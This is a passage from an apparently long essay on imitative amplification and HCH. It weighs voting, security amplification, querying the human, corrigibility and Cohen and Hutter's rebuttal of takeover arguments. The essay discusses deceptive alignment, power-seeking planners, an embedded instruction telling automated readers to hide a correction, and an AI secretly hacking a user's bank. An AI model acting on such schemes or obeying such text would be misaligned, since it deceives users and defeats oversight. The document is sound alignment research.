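Using different models helps more. Li and Hai found an average ρ of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families, so developers might train several versions of H′ from different base models. But the voters would still share many errors. In a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't identify which one. Better models may not solve this, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models' mistakes grow more similar as they become more capable.

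These results are compatible with MAKER, which used one small model throughout, because that model's errors were mostly random slips. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times. But a model that misjudges whether a claim is true tends to misjudge it every time. The breakfast tree contains questions prone to each kind of error. Voting should help with "What was attendance the year before?", where a copy may occasionally read the wrong row of a table. It will help much less with "Does the report rule out other causes?" if every copy overlooks the same cause.

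Voting can't remove H's own blind spots either, since faithful copies reproduce them.

### Questions that defeat every copy

Rohin Shah raised a related objection to Christiano's proposal. The voting scheme assumes that a copy has a small chance of failing on any given question. If a copy is more likely than not to fail on some question, voting makes failure more likely. When each copy fails 60% of the time, a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time. When each copy fails 90% of the time, the vote fails 97% of the time.

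Shah concluded that reliability amplification must be meant for failures of motivation that don't depend on the question, and asked where such failures would come from. A copy would presumably turn hostile in response to something it had read. If no input could make it turn hostile, it would have no failure rate to reduce.

In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano separates the two problems using himself as an example. On one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of his copies could handle that, because two of them would almost never have the urge on the same day. But a clever argument might persuade him to sabotage the group, and the same argument would then persuade all ten copies in a group of ten. He calls such an input an "attack", and calls the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members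 "security amplification".

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, connects this to imitative amplification. If one part of the question tree produces an adversarial answer, the damage could spread to the rest. FAR.AI rated the risk as medium. The model would be well placed to find its own weak points, but imitation training does little to encourage this. High ability doesn't guarantee protection, as FAR.AI's researchers showed by training an attacker that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

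Christiano proposes to defend against attacks by breaking questions into pieces too simple to contain one. He measures the complexity of a question Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the chance that someone picking questions at random, without ill intent, would pick Q. For example, "What was attendance the year before?" could come up while answering thousands of larger questions, so it has a relatively high probability and low complexity. An attacker who writes the larger question has little control over the wording of such a small one.

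If the simplest attack on one person is more complex than any piece a copy sees, no copy sees an attack. A group built this way should resist more complex attacks than one person can, and a group of such groups should resist even more complex ones. The defence depends on restricting what each copy sees, so the system loses some of H's abilities.

Developers can partly test whether simple questions are safe. Christiano estimated that ten people could produce about 2 million test questions a year, and that choosing them with some care would find attacks ten to a thousand times faster than picking them at random. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, but not that 10³⁰ would.

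A group of copies may be unsafe even if each copy is safe. One copy might describe what the user wants, and another might work out which action best fits that description. If the description is slightly wrong, the group may pursue something harmful even though each copy did its job sensibly. Christiano also noted that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that M inherits from H, not those that imperfect training adds.

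### Asking the human instead of taking a vote

When copies disagree, the system can also query the real H, as the 2021 imitator by Cohen and colleagues does. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading candidate policies assigns to that action, and queries H the rest of the time. If one candidate assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.3, the imitator answers "yes" with probability 0.3 and "no" with probability 0.1, and queries H the remaining 60% of the time.

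Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of possible actions, and w the starting weight of H's true policy. A cut-off c determines which candidates count as leading, and a smaller c keeps more of them. Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

|A| × c⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Because this total is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, but it may shrink slowly. If it fell as 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

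The true policy stays among the leading candidates forever with probability at least 1 − c/w, so developers should set c well below w. But such a small c makes the bound on the number of questions the imitator asks enormous. In the travel-agency example, with 17 possible actions and c = 10⁻¹⁴, the bound is about 10⁵⁰, while the imitator asked fewer than 500 questions on average. The researchers say they don't know whether a better bound is possible.

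They also proved that events extremely unlikely with H in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. This result covers harms of any size, whereas earlier guarantees for imitation learning assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be. But the upper bound on an event's probability shrinks very slowly as the event becomes rarer under H, so the bound is too loose to be of much use for moderately rare events.

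The researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested using the same idea in amplification. The system would ask a real person only when past data left several plausible but conflicting predictions of what that person would do, and would need to ask less and less often. Kosoy noted that the existing theory isn't practical to implement and that amplification would need its own analysis.

The idea suits H′ well. The candidates are likely to disagree about unusual transcripts missing from H's records, and the system could interrupt H′ and ask H whenever they do. The idea is harder to apply to M, because H can't answer a large question alone. When predictions of M's answer conflict, the system would have to run the amplified procedure again, with H stepping in wherever the candidates for H′ disagree.

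H could also have to do a lot of work. The travel-agency imitator asked for help on about 1.5% of its steps. At that rate, a full tree of 88,573 calls would send about 1,300 to H, which would take more than 300 hours at fifteen minutes each. With distillation, developers never have to run the whole tree at once, and the rate should fall as the data accumulate.

Shared errors cause trouble here too. In the theory, H's true policy is always one of the candidates, so if every other candidate is wrong, the true policy's prediction differs from theirs and the imitator queries H. In practice, the candidates might be a handful of neural networks with similar training. If they all make the same confident mistake, the system won't query H.

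## Does a copy that is nearly faithful stay safe?

Most of the errors counted so far have been competence errors, where a copy tries to help and gets something wrong. An alignment error, where a copy works against the user, can do more damage in one answer than many misread tables. Imitation seems to offer some protection against alignment errors, because if H is a decent person and M copies H exactly, M is as decent as H.

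In a long critique of Christiano's approach in March 2018, Yudkowsky said he would be content for someone like Christiano to hold enormous power, because he would expect to get it back. He accepted that an exact copy would deserve the same trust, but a system trained to maximise Christiano's approval would not. Christiano was not proposing exact copies, so Yudkowsky asked how quickly this safety is lost as the copy becomes less accurate, which nobody had shown.

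### The Rubik's Cube program

In Yudkowsky's example, developers ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube (X). They can run the program on thousands of scrambled cubes, count its moves and train the AI to do better. But the program might also use the computer's memory chips to transmit mobile-phone signals (Y). Testing the program on cubes won't reveal Y, and the developers can't test for every side effect like Y because they can't list them all.

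Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. X is easy to check, but people want a program that the AI optimised for X and nothing else. A careful team has to solve new problems to get one, while a careless team can train on the cube test and stop there. Yudkowsky thought that difficulties of this kind could together add about two years to a project.

An exact copy of H avoids all this. If H wouldn't hide a transmitter in a cube solver, neither would the copy, and nobody has to think of transmitters in advance. For an inexact copy, Yudkowsky's answer depended on the kind of inexactness:

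- **The outputs differ by a small distance.** He expected the protection to vanish quickly against a clever adversary. If a program of 10,000 characters differs from H's in only 1% of them, that still leaves 100 characters in which to hide something.
- **The copy is the same person, but five IQ points less clever.** The protection mostly survives, provided that developers know for sure that this is the only difference.
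- **The copy passes a Turing test, so people can't tell it from a person.** The protection is gone for any Y that people can't detect.

The second kind is the one developers would want, but none of the usual fidelity measures can certify it.

### Why not simply insist on an exact copy?

Yudkowsky argued that copying someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. A program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, is easier to build than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. Similarly, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that could pass for a person under any questioning would need every ability the questions could test, in addition to its own abilities, so it would probably be smarter than anyone alive.

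Developers would then need a dangerously powerful AI before they could start using their safety method. If they used a weaker AI, they would get a less faithful copy, and would again have to ask how faithful a copy must be to be safe.

To state what would satisfy him, Yudkowsky let D stand for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows. A D-imitation copies a person to within D. Developers combine D-imitations into an amplified system, train a model to copy that system to within D, and repeat. He called the results DD-imitations. In the breakfast example, H′ is a D-imitation of H, while M is a DD-imitation because it copies a system that already contains copies. Yudkowsky said he would start to take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed four things:

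1. Developers can build AIs capable of both kinds of imitation before some other AI destroys the world.
2. Both kinds reliably preserve the goodness of the people they copy, despite the imperfections.
3. Together the copies are capable enough to do something that removes the danger from other AIs, and the goodness of the parts actually governs what the whole does.
4. Developers can either trust a single powerful AI to do the copying honestly, or combine many untrustworthy ones safely and at reasonable cost.

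He asked why, if they could trust a single AI that far, they wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. The second option in the last condition would need few human samples and a slowdown closer to 20-fold than a million-fold. But Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

A rough calculation shows why Yudkowsky worried about the number of samples needed. Suppose a tree passes around a quadrillion messages, and an adversary can ruin the result by corrupting a billion of them. A dishonest predictor of H then needs to assign corrupt messages a total probability of only one in a million. Each time developers compare its predictions with a real message from H, its weight relative to an honest predictor is multiplied by 1 − 10⁻⁶. It still has 37% of its starting weight after a million comparisons, and about a thousandth after seven million.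 With a million predictors to choose from, some dishonest ones would do better than this by chance, so he put the requirement at 14 million comparisons. He assumed that each comparison would take a day of someone's thinking, for a total of more than 38,000 years of human work.

Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a fixed number of samples for each dishonest predictor. He had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons. For example, he suspected that even a million predictors might not include an honest one.

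### Copies that blunder but mean well

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He thought that inaccuracy alone would not make a copy act against its users, and that this would require optimisation, meaning a search for actions that serve a goal people don't share. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat the process.

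Copies built this way could, in his words, "mess up all over the place", but a copy much less clever than H need not be any less well-meaning. It might read 91% as 19%, forget to ask about other causes and lose track of the question without trying to mislead anyone. Such copies might be too incompetent to be useful, and amplification would have to fix that.

This makes closeness to H less important, and showing that a copy contains no harmful optimisation more important. Christiano relied on two further methods for that.

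The first is informed oversight, in which a stronger overseer, such as H with several copies of M, examines a weaker model's actions with some access to how the model chose them. For example, the model might share its weights with a second model that explains the first model's actions. The hope is that a model able to design a hidden transmitter also has the information needed to expose it.

The second method is training for the worst case. Developers search for inputs on which the model would behave badly, try to prove none exist, or study its internal workings until they can see why it wouldn't do so. Christiano considered both methods hard, and said he would largely give up hope for his approach if either turned out to be impossible.

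The search for bad inputs doesn't have to succeed every time. If the overseer misses a dangerous input in 10% of attempts, the chance that ten independent attempts all miss it is one in ten billion. An overseer that usually does well can therefore provide a strong guarantee about another model's worst behaviour. But the attempts are not independent if the overseer has a blind spot for that model. Christiano answered that checking the current model would make up about half of the overseer's training, so an overseer that kept failing at it could not be performing well on average. That helps only if training detects the failures, and a search that misses a dangerous input looks much the same as a search where none exists.

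He also wanted the model to leave a wide margin around catastrophe by staying far from anything irreversible, which would not require matching H in every detail. A critic replied that for a large task, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe can't be separated from the rest of the work. Many small decisions could go wrong from a shared cause, even if each error would be tolerable alone.

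### Does corrigibility repair its own errors?

Christiano also hoped that corrigibility, the extreme caution about whether one is really helping, would keep small errors from accumulating. An agent with slightly wrong preferences would normally want its successors to share them, so the error would persist or grow. A corrigible agent knows that it understands H's preferences only roughly, and that H would want it to understand them better. It therefore wants its successors to share H's preferences rather than its own. Many starting points would lead to the same good result, which Christiano described as a broad "basin of attraction".

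An agent would not need to understand people well to start inside the basin. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* quotes him as saying that only the vaguest understanding of humans is needed to guess that they would disapprove of an AI killing them. A more recent essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, makes a related case for "error tolerance". Its author wants AIs that are safe mainly because they are ready to reject rogue actions, and thinks this leaves more room for mistakes than giving an AI the right long-term goals.

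Yudkowsky thought corrigibility probably has a simple core, simpler than human values as a whole, but he doubted that training on human examples would find it. As an analogy, he described a superintelligent mind that reasons perfectly except that it believes 51 (3 × 17) is prime. Such a mind is possible, but the rest of its arithmetic would keep giving it reasons to correct that belief, and training on people's guesses about how it would behave would be unlikely to produce it. He argued that deference is just as unnatural, because almost any way of thinking gives a capable agent reasons to stop deferring.

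Yudkowsky also expected trained models to contain "squiggles", ordinary-looking inputs that make a model do something strange. A powerful system is likely to run into them because it generates unusual inputs. Christiano replied that developers would keep training on whatever inputs the system generated, and that his plan didn't rely on corrigibility carrying over from familiar situations to new ones. Christiano put the chance that alignment methods would scale up without much extra work at more than one in three, and believed Yudkowsky put it at less than one in ten.

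The basin of corrigibility protects against only some kinds of error. A model that behaves corrigibly until it can safely betray its users was never in the basin. Christiano granted this and claimed only that a small loss of accuracy can't push a model out. In his view, leaving the basin takes a distinct kind of failure, which worst-case training would have to catch. Others doubt that the basin protects even against gradual errors, because making an AI more corrigible may require a substantial redesign, and a change that large could put the AI outside the basin.

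*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) describes the basin as an abstract way to talk about engineers testing a system, finding its faults and fixing them. Corrigibility matters to the engineers because agents that lack it would have reasons to interfere with this work. On this reading, the engineers do much of the correcting. Direct evidence is scarce. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, said in an interview recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed up on his proposal.

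M also has little opportunity to repair anything in imitative amplification, because it doesn't design its successor and affects it only through the subanswers it gives H or H′. A cautious M could reply "The report uses two definitions of attendance; which do you mean?", and H could then fix the question. If M loses that habit in distillation, it confidently gives a figure instead, and H has no sign that the question needs fixing.

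### Copying Bob

The argument resumed in 2021. Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) described how developers might build safe AI with current machine learning methods. In the comments, Edouard Harris tried to restate the dispute using the example of a trustworthy, clever man called Bob. If developers could run Bob's brain as software at a million times normal speed, he could spend a million years on the problem in one calendar year. They can't, but perhaps they could train a model on Bob's behaviour and speed up the model.

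Yudkowsky's main objection was that the imitations would be flawed, and that giving them enormous amounts of work would be fatal. He wrote that copies good enough to avoid this would arrive many years too late. Harris had assumed the main objection was the difficulty of finding a Bob whom everyone could trust with so much power. After Yudkowsky corrected him, Harris suggested that on this view the errors could be random, with no adversary behind them. Yudkowsky answered, "Closer, yeah." He added that sufficiently strange work would eventually break even a perfectly copied Bob, but that he expected HCH schemes to fail long before that.

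Yudkowsky gave no rate at which random errors become deadly, and his claim that they do is less obvious than his point about adversaries. If someone changes 100 characters of a cube solver at random, the program will almost certainly crash rather than become a transmitter. Voting can also remove many independent random errors. Random damage is more worrying when it changes a disposition that affects every later decision. A Bob who has lost a little of his reluctance to deceive might still produce fluent, competent work, and every copy in the tree would share the loss.

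Hubinger agreed with Yudkowsky about plain imitative amplification. He wrote that if developers know only that a model seems to behave like Bob, it is clearly not safe to amplify and probably not safe to train. The model may have a goal of its own that happens to produce Bob-like behaviour.

Hubinger wanted a model that is trying to imitate amplified Bob, and evidence of this from its internal workings. That goal would not be enough to make most agents safe, since an agent trying to imitate well might seize more computing power to do it better. He therefore looked for a simple class of "myopic" agents, whose only goal is to produce the right next action, regardless of its effects on the world. Developers would also need tools to tell whether a given model belonged to this class.

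Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't pick up HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with some substitute goal, so the plan included further steps. He offered a decision theory called LCDT as proof that safe imitators can exist in principle. An LCDT agent assumes its actions can't influence other agents. Joe Collman, another commenter, thought this would remove the bad incentives but leave the agent too broken to be useful, because simulating HCH means reasoning about the people inside it.

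### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter defend a more optimistic view in a November 2025 *AI Magazine* paper. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. Training pushes an advanced imitator away from such behavior. They conclude that anyone who predicts disaster has to justify every step with great care.

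They then rebut six arguments for expecting such a disaster. Five are drawn from Yudkowsky, Christiano, the writer Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger and colleagues, and go roughly as follows.

| Argument | How imitation leads to disaster | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Director | Good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part that chooses wants accuracy, and seizes the world's resources to get it. | That part has only ever affected the computation it sits in. The simplest model of its own effects stops there. |
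| Cartesian Demon | The predictor suspects that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and reproduces the "mistakes" they insert. | Whatever rule the beings use to choose the data explains the data more simply without the beings. |
| Character Destiny | The imitator continues a story about a superintelligent AI until the AI takes over. | It writes what a human author would write, and human authors don't know a plan that would work in reality. |
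| Rational Subroutine | An imitator of human planning must contain a planner, which plans to gain control. | The planner works out what a person would do. Nothing carries out its plans in the world. |
| Deceptive Alignment | An agent inside the model imitates well during training and pursues its own goal afterwards. | It has little reason to believe in a world that outlasts the current training step. If all it does is approve the imitation, training will replace it with something simpler. |

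Cohen and Hutter are less confident in their last reply than in the others, because part of it depends on how the network is built. In some designs, the agent and the component that imitates people could share the same weights.

Cohen and colleagues limit their claim to systems trained to be human-like. They contrast these with agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk. They describe all the cutting-edge language models of 2025 as reinforcement learners that were kept close to a purely predictive model during training. Their argument would not straightforwardly apply to an H′ built from such a model.

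The opening premise also has a gap. No human has taken total control, but none has had an easy chance to, so the data don't show what people would do if they had one. The argument is more convincing if copying people also leaves a machine with roughly human abilities.

### Krueger's planner without limits

The machine learning researcher David Krueger makes the sixth argument in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a model that copies their decisions well will probably learn something like their planning process, but it won't learn it exactly. For example, the person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, while the model learns the same process without the limit. A planner without such limits has reasons to acquire power whatever its goal.

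Krueger was quite unsure how much this mattered. He noted that the mistakes might be harmless and that developers could restrict the kinds of model they train to rule out planning.

Cohen and Hutter take the worry to be that "accomplish X optimally" is a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and even people's most careful efforts, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, look nothing like the behaviour of an agent that would first seize the world's resources to make sure it succeeded. A model that acted like a person in most situations and like a limitless optimiser in a few would be an oddly complicated explanation of that data. Training should find any small change that would make the model fit the data better.

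That answers Krueger well, but only if the training data includes a situation where the unlimited planner would have acted differently from H. H's records may not include one, because H spends fifteen minutes on each call and writes only notes, subquestions and answers. When the task is to find last year's attendance figure, for example, a planner that looks a week ahead and one that looks a century ahead both write "91%".

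### From one copy to a tree of copies

Cohen and Hutter consider a single imitator of a human and don't discuss amplification. A commenter under *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* said that Christiano's later plans asked a model to copy only a small part of human behaviour. That part might be simple enough to learn exactly, which would answer Krueger's objection, but the commenter added that the same problem would return at the higher distillation steps.

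H′ and M do fit the argument to different degrees.

| What the argument relies on | H′, which copies H | M, which copies Amp(M) |
|---|---|---|
| People know how the target behaves | Yes, from H's records and from history | No. Nobody has watched thousands of copies of H work on one question |
| The target can't take over the world | Very likely | Unknown, since amplification is meant to exceed what one person can do |
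| The model sees no sign that its outputs affect anything | Mostly, if H writes all the training records | Doubtful, since earlier versions of M helped produce the training data |

The reply to the Character Destiny argument shows the difference. A human author can't write a plan that would defeat humanity, so a copy of the author can't either. But HCH might be able to write one, and if it did, a faithful M would reproduce it. The fact that no human has ever written such a plan would then no longer be evidence that M is safe. M's safety would depend on whether HCH is safe.

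The number of calls also matters, but how much depends on the kind of doubt that remains about a single copy. Suppose each call independently has a one-in-a-million chance of turning hostile. A tree of 88,573 calls would then contain at least one hostile answer about 8.5% of the time, and voting or checking could stop many of those answers. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that Cohen and Hutter have overlooked something and that imitators of this kind are hostile in general. Adding calls doesn't change that 1%, but if it happens, every copy is hostile and voting fails because there is no honest majority.

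Even a tree of faithful copies could do harm that no member intends. Yudkowsky compared such a tree to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce fluent Chinese replies. The room as a whole can do something the person inside doesn't understand. Similarly, good people could operate a system whose purpose none of them can see, and their goodness would have no effect on the system.

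Christiano accepted that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation together without knowing it, and that amplification fails if they do. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether people can divide up difficult thinking without this happening. He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them experimentally.

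## Which parts of the human's work must be copied faithfully?

So far ε has stood for any mistake in a copied step. But H does several jobs within one call, and a copy could be good at some and poor at others. If only some jobs need close copying, developers can spend H's limited time on those and accept less accurate copying of the others.

### Seven jobs and seven errors

The table uses the breakfast question to show copying errors in each job, one error at a time. The correct verdict is yes in every row except the last, which uses an altered report.

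| Job | A copying error | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | The top copy takes "raised attendance" to mean only that attendance went up | Still yes, but it would be yes for any report in which attendance went up |
| Splitting it | The top copy never asks about other causes | Still yes, but it would be yes even if the same schools had also got free buses |
| Answering the smallest pieces | A copy misreads 94% as 84% | Question 1 comes back "No, it fell by seven points", so the verdict is no |
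| Judging and combining subanswers | A copy treats two schools' incomplete records as fatal, though the rise remains without them | Question 3 comes back "yes", so the verdict is no |
| Noticing errors | After the misreading above, the caller accepts the seven-point fall | The verdict stays no, where H would probably have asked again |
| Asking when unsure | A copy receives "Attendance in the schools that lost?" and guesses that they lost funding, not the lottery | It reports a rise in the wrong schools, other causes look likely, and the verdict is no |
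| Refusing manipulative input | An appendix withdraws the finding, but also tells automated readers to report no corrections, and a copy obeys | Yes, when it should now be no |

The first two errors don't change the verdict here because the claim is true. A copy that skips a check gives the wrong verdict only when the check would have failed. Developers who estimated ε by counting wrong verdicts on sound reports would miss both errors, so they also need test cases in which the tempting answer is false.

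### How much fidelity does each job need?

Three things determine how accurate a copy has to be at a job: how often the job comes up, how far an error spreads, and whether a later step can catch it. Let n be the number of times the job comes up in a tree, s the chance that an uncaught error changes the final answer, and c the chance that a later step catches it. The job then ruins the final answer with probability of at most about

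n × ε × s × (1 − c).

Suppose developers accept a 1% risk from each job, and s is 0.5 throughout. The breakfast tree has nine small questions. If asking again catches 90% of misreadings, copies can misread up to 2.2% of the time. The tree has only four splits, but if later steps catch 10% of bad ones, copies can get at most 0.56% of splits wrong. These values of s and c are invented, but they show how a less frequent job can need closer copying.

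Applying the same test to all the jobs suggests the following order, starting with those that need the most fidelity.

| Job | How often it comes up | How far an error spreads | Can a later step catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing manipulative input | Rarely | Possibly to every copy that sees the same text | Hardly ever, since the text may fool the checkers too |
| Understanding the question | All 13 calls | To everything below the call, and to its answer | Sometimes, if the reply looks off the point |
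| Splitting it | 4 calls | To everything below the call, and to its answer | Rarely, because a missing question leaves no trace |
| Judging and combining | 4 calls | To the answers above | Sometimes, if the caller asks for reasons |
| Asking when unsure | When a question is unclear | As far as the misunderstanding | Rarely, because a confident guess looks like an answer |
| Noticing errors | After another error | As far as the missed error | Often, since each caller above gets another chance |
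| Answering the smallest pieces | 9 calls | To the answers above | Usually, by asking again or taking a vote |

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* supports ranking splitting and judgement high among the parts to copy faithfully. A mistake by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and a mistake lower down does damage if the people who use the result aren't careful. H can hand most of the work to others, but still has to choose a good way to divide it and tell the caller how far to trust the result. Failures can also go unnoticed when every step looks sensible on its own and nobody sees the whole.

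Ought describes two ways to make bad splits easier to catch. One is to keep every piece of work open after H has answered, so that someone can later add a missing question and pass the correction up the tree. The other is to let H call up a record of the entire tree and ask helpers to examine it. The second may require the same skill it is meant to repair, because the helpers would have to understand a huge computation while each sees only a small part. Both methods also need a tree to inspect, which a distilled M does not leave.

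#### Where the ranking could be wrong

The ranking is an argument from the structure of the tree, and its last two columns are guesses. It depends heavily on whether errors fade or grow on their way up. A level k steps below the top has bᵏ calls, and an error there reaches the top with a chance of about αᵏ, so the level contributes (bα)ᵏε to the risk. For a tree with b = 3 and d = 10, in which every call has the same ε:

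| α | bα | Share of the risk from the top call | Share from the bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6% | 34% |

The first few splits and judgements matter far more than misread tables when errors fade. If errors grow instead, the bottom level accounts for a large part of the problem, though still less than its two-thirds share of the calls.

Shared errors could also change the ranking. Answering the smallest pieces comes last because asking again usually corrects a mistake, but that won't help if every copy misreads the same kind of table. The jobs may also not be separable in practice. H does them in one train of thought, and a model that splits questions badly may do so because it misunderstands them.

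The ranking applies mainly to H′. A caller who gives M a piece sees only the answer, even when M has replaced thousands of calls. If the answer is wrong, the caller can't tell whether M misread a figure or failed to consider other causes.

### Style can vary, but standards can't

The ranking omits H's style because most of it doesn't affect the answer. Suppose H has eight equally common ways of writing "Yes, by three points", and a copy always uses the same one. The total variation distance between H's output distribution and the copy's is 0.875, yet the caller gets the same information from both. Much of the difficulty of perfect imitation, such as fooling a scholar who knows Shusaku's games, comes from matching style in this way. Developers could ignore these stylistic differences by scoring copies on selected features of their output.

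A simple check is to change the habit and see whether any answer changes. H can ask about the lottery before or after the attendance figures without affecting the answer. But if H writes "probably" for a 60% chance and "almost certainly" for 95%, a copy that swaps the two changes what the caller believes, so that choice of words is part of H's judgement. Adding a new quirk is riskier than dropping one of H's, because an odd phrasing may confuse another copy that has seen only H's phrasing. The subliminal learning experiments also suggest that a model's own habits can pass on traits H never had.

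The model has less freedom to depart from H when it splits questions and judges answers. The split determines which facts can reach the top of the tree, and H's judgement is the tree's only standard for a good answer.

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky used a comparison to Go to explain why that standard matters. DeepMind's AlphaGo could learn from its own searches because the rules of Go settle who has won. Yudkowsky imagined a network that has only a learned intuition for good moves, which improves somewhat if the network runs for longer. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, run the second network for longer still, and repeat. Progress stops when the original intuition can't improve any further, because the later networks have no outside score to show whether they are playing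 better. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the starting agent already has the capacity to become very smart in the limit.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting H think for as long as H likes. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected that even people with only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers.

Relying on the starting agent's own standards makes it more important to copy judgement faithfully. Suppose H knows that a lottery gives better evidence than a comparison between schools that volunteered and schools that didn't, but H′ hasn't learned this. A bigger tree of the same copies will collect more evidence but weigh it just as badly.

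### Knowledge that H can't put into words

H′ learned to split the 2018 puzzles from tens of thousands of examples, but everything it had to learn could be written as a short program. People also know many things they can't write down as rules. Wei Dai argued in 2018 that amplification would lose this knowledge even if every copy were perfect.

His example was translation. Someone who has read thousands of English phrases with their French translations develops a feel for the right wording, but may only be able to use it by reading a whole sentence and seeing what comes to mind. If one copy gets the first half of the sentence and another gets the second half, neither can use that feel. Better imitation wouldn't help, because H would fail at the same task.

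Dai thought the same was true of being helpful. To handle a request well, a person forms a picture of the user, works out what the user probably means, and weighs the request against the user's morals and the need to keep the user in control. Much of this happens without conscious rules. If copies divide up even the work of deciding how to split a request, none of them sees enough of the request to use these skills. Dai expected the resulting system to be too literal and to misread ambiguous language without noticing the ambiguity.

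In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed and awarded half the money to Dai's post and the discussion around it.

#### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted this loss in *universality and security amplification*, where he proposed to "go on breaking tasks down anyway", even though translations get worse when no translator sees the entire sentence. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion or so most common questions.

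On this view, enough of these overseers working together must still be able to become arbitrarily capable. They don't need to remember French if they know how to relearn it from dictionaries, texts and human translators, and can store what they learn. A faithful copy of H would then need H's ability to use information, but not all the information in H's head.

Christiano was also not very worried about intuition. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's critique, he argued that people can divide up anything they can state formally, with each person keeping track of one condition in a theory. Intuition would then mainly be a quick way to reach conclusions that people could reach slowly by formal reasoning, and amplification is well suited to replacing one person's fast thinking with slow thinking by many people.

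Creative ideas are harder to replace. Dai pointed out in the comments on *Prize for probable problems* that a solution may suddenly occur to someone after years of thought, and that people can't inspect the mental habits that produced it. Christiano suggested that copies could search through many ideas of the kind people tend to propose, and check each one. With this method, the copies could be worse than H at having ideas, but they would have to be very good at judging them, because a large search may also find an idea that fools them.

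Dai had two objections to relearning skills from outside sources. First, if the small steps contribute little beyond following literal instructions, it isn't clear why amplification is better than training a model on those sources directly. Second, the system would face the same choice again when it learned from outside experts, because showing an expert a long passage could expose them to manipulation, while showing only fragments would lose the knowledge the system needs.

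Part of the dispute was about which jobs matter most. Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano called this a competence error, which a reasonably capable system could probably avoid and the broad basin of corrigibility could tolerate. He wanted copies that never work against the user, and hoped their understanding of the user would improve with amplification. Dai later noted that he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano. By Christiano's standard, understanding the question would rank lower, at least in the early rounds.

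A copy that means well can meet that standard and still give a wrong answer, and someone who wants to know whether breakfasts raised attendance needs the right one. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano also worried that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to split safely into smaller parts. He listed this first among the obstacles he thought might be fatal.

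### Limiting what each copy sees

Whether a part of thinking is "too big" depends on how much each copy can look at. In 2018, William Saunders distinguished two versions of the method. A high-bandwidth overseer, such as H in the breakfast example, has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can respond only to inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along unread.

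To see how small these inputs are, Saunders converted Christiano's two guesses about safety, 10⁸ possible inputs as probably safe and 10³⁰ as probably unsafe, into everyday units:

| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a list of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
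| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

If the set of possible inputs were small enough, developers could record H's response to each one and replace H with a lookup table. At thirty seconds per entry, 500 people could fill in 10⁸ entries in about a year, if they could agree on what H would write. Developers could then compare H′ with the table entry by entry, instead of estimating its accuracy from a sample. No copy would receive an input that H hadn't already handled, so no copy could receive all of a manipulative argument that was too long to fit into one entry.

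#### What H loses

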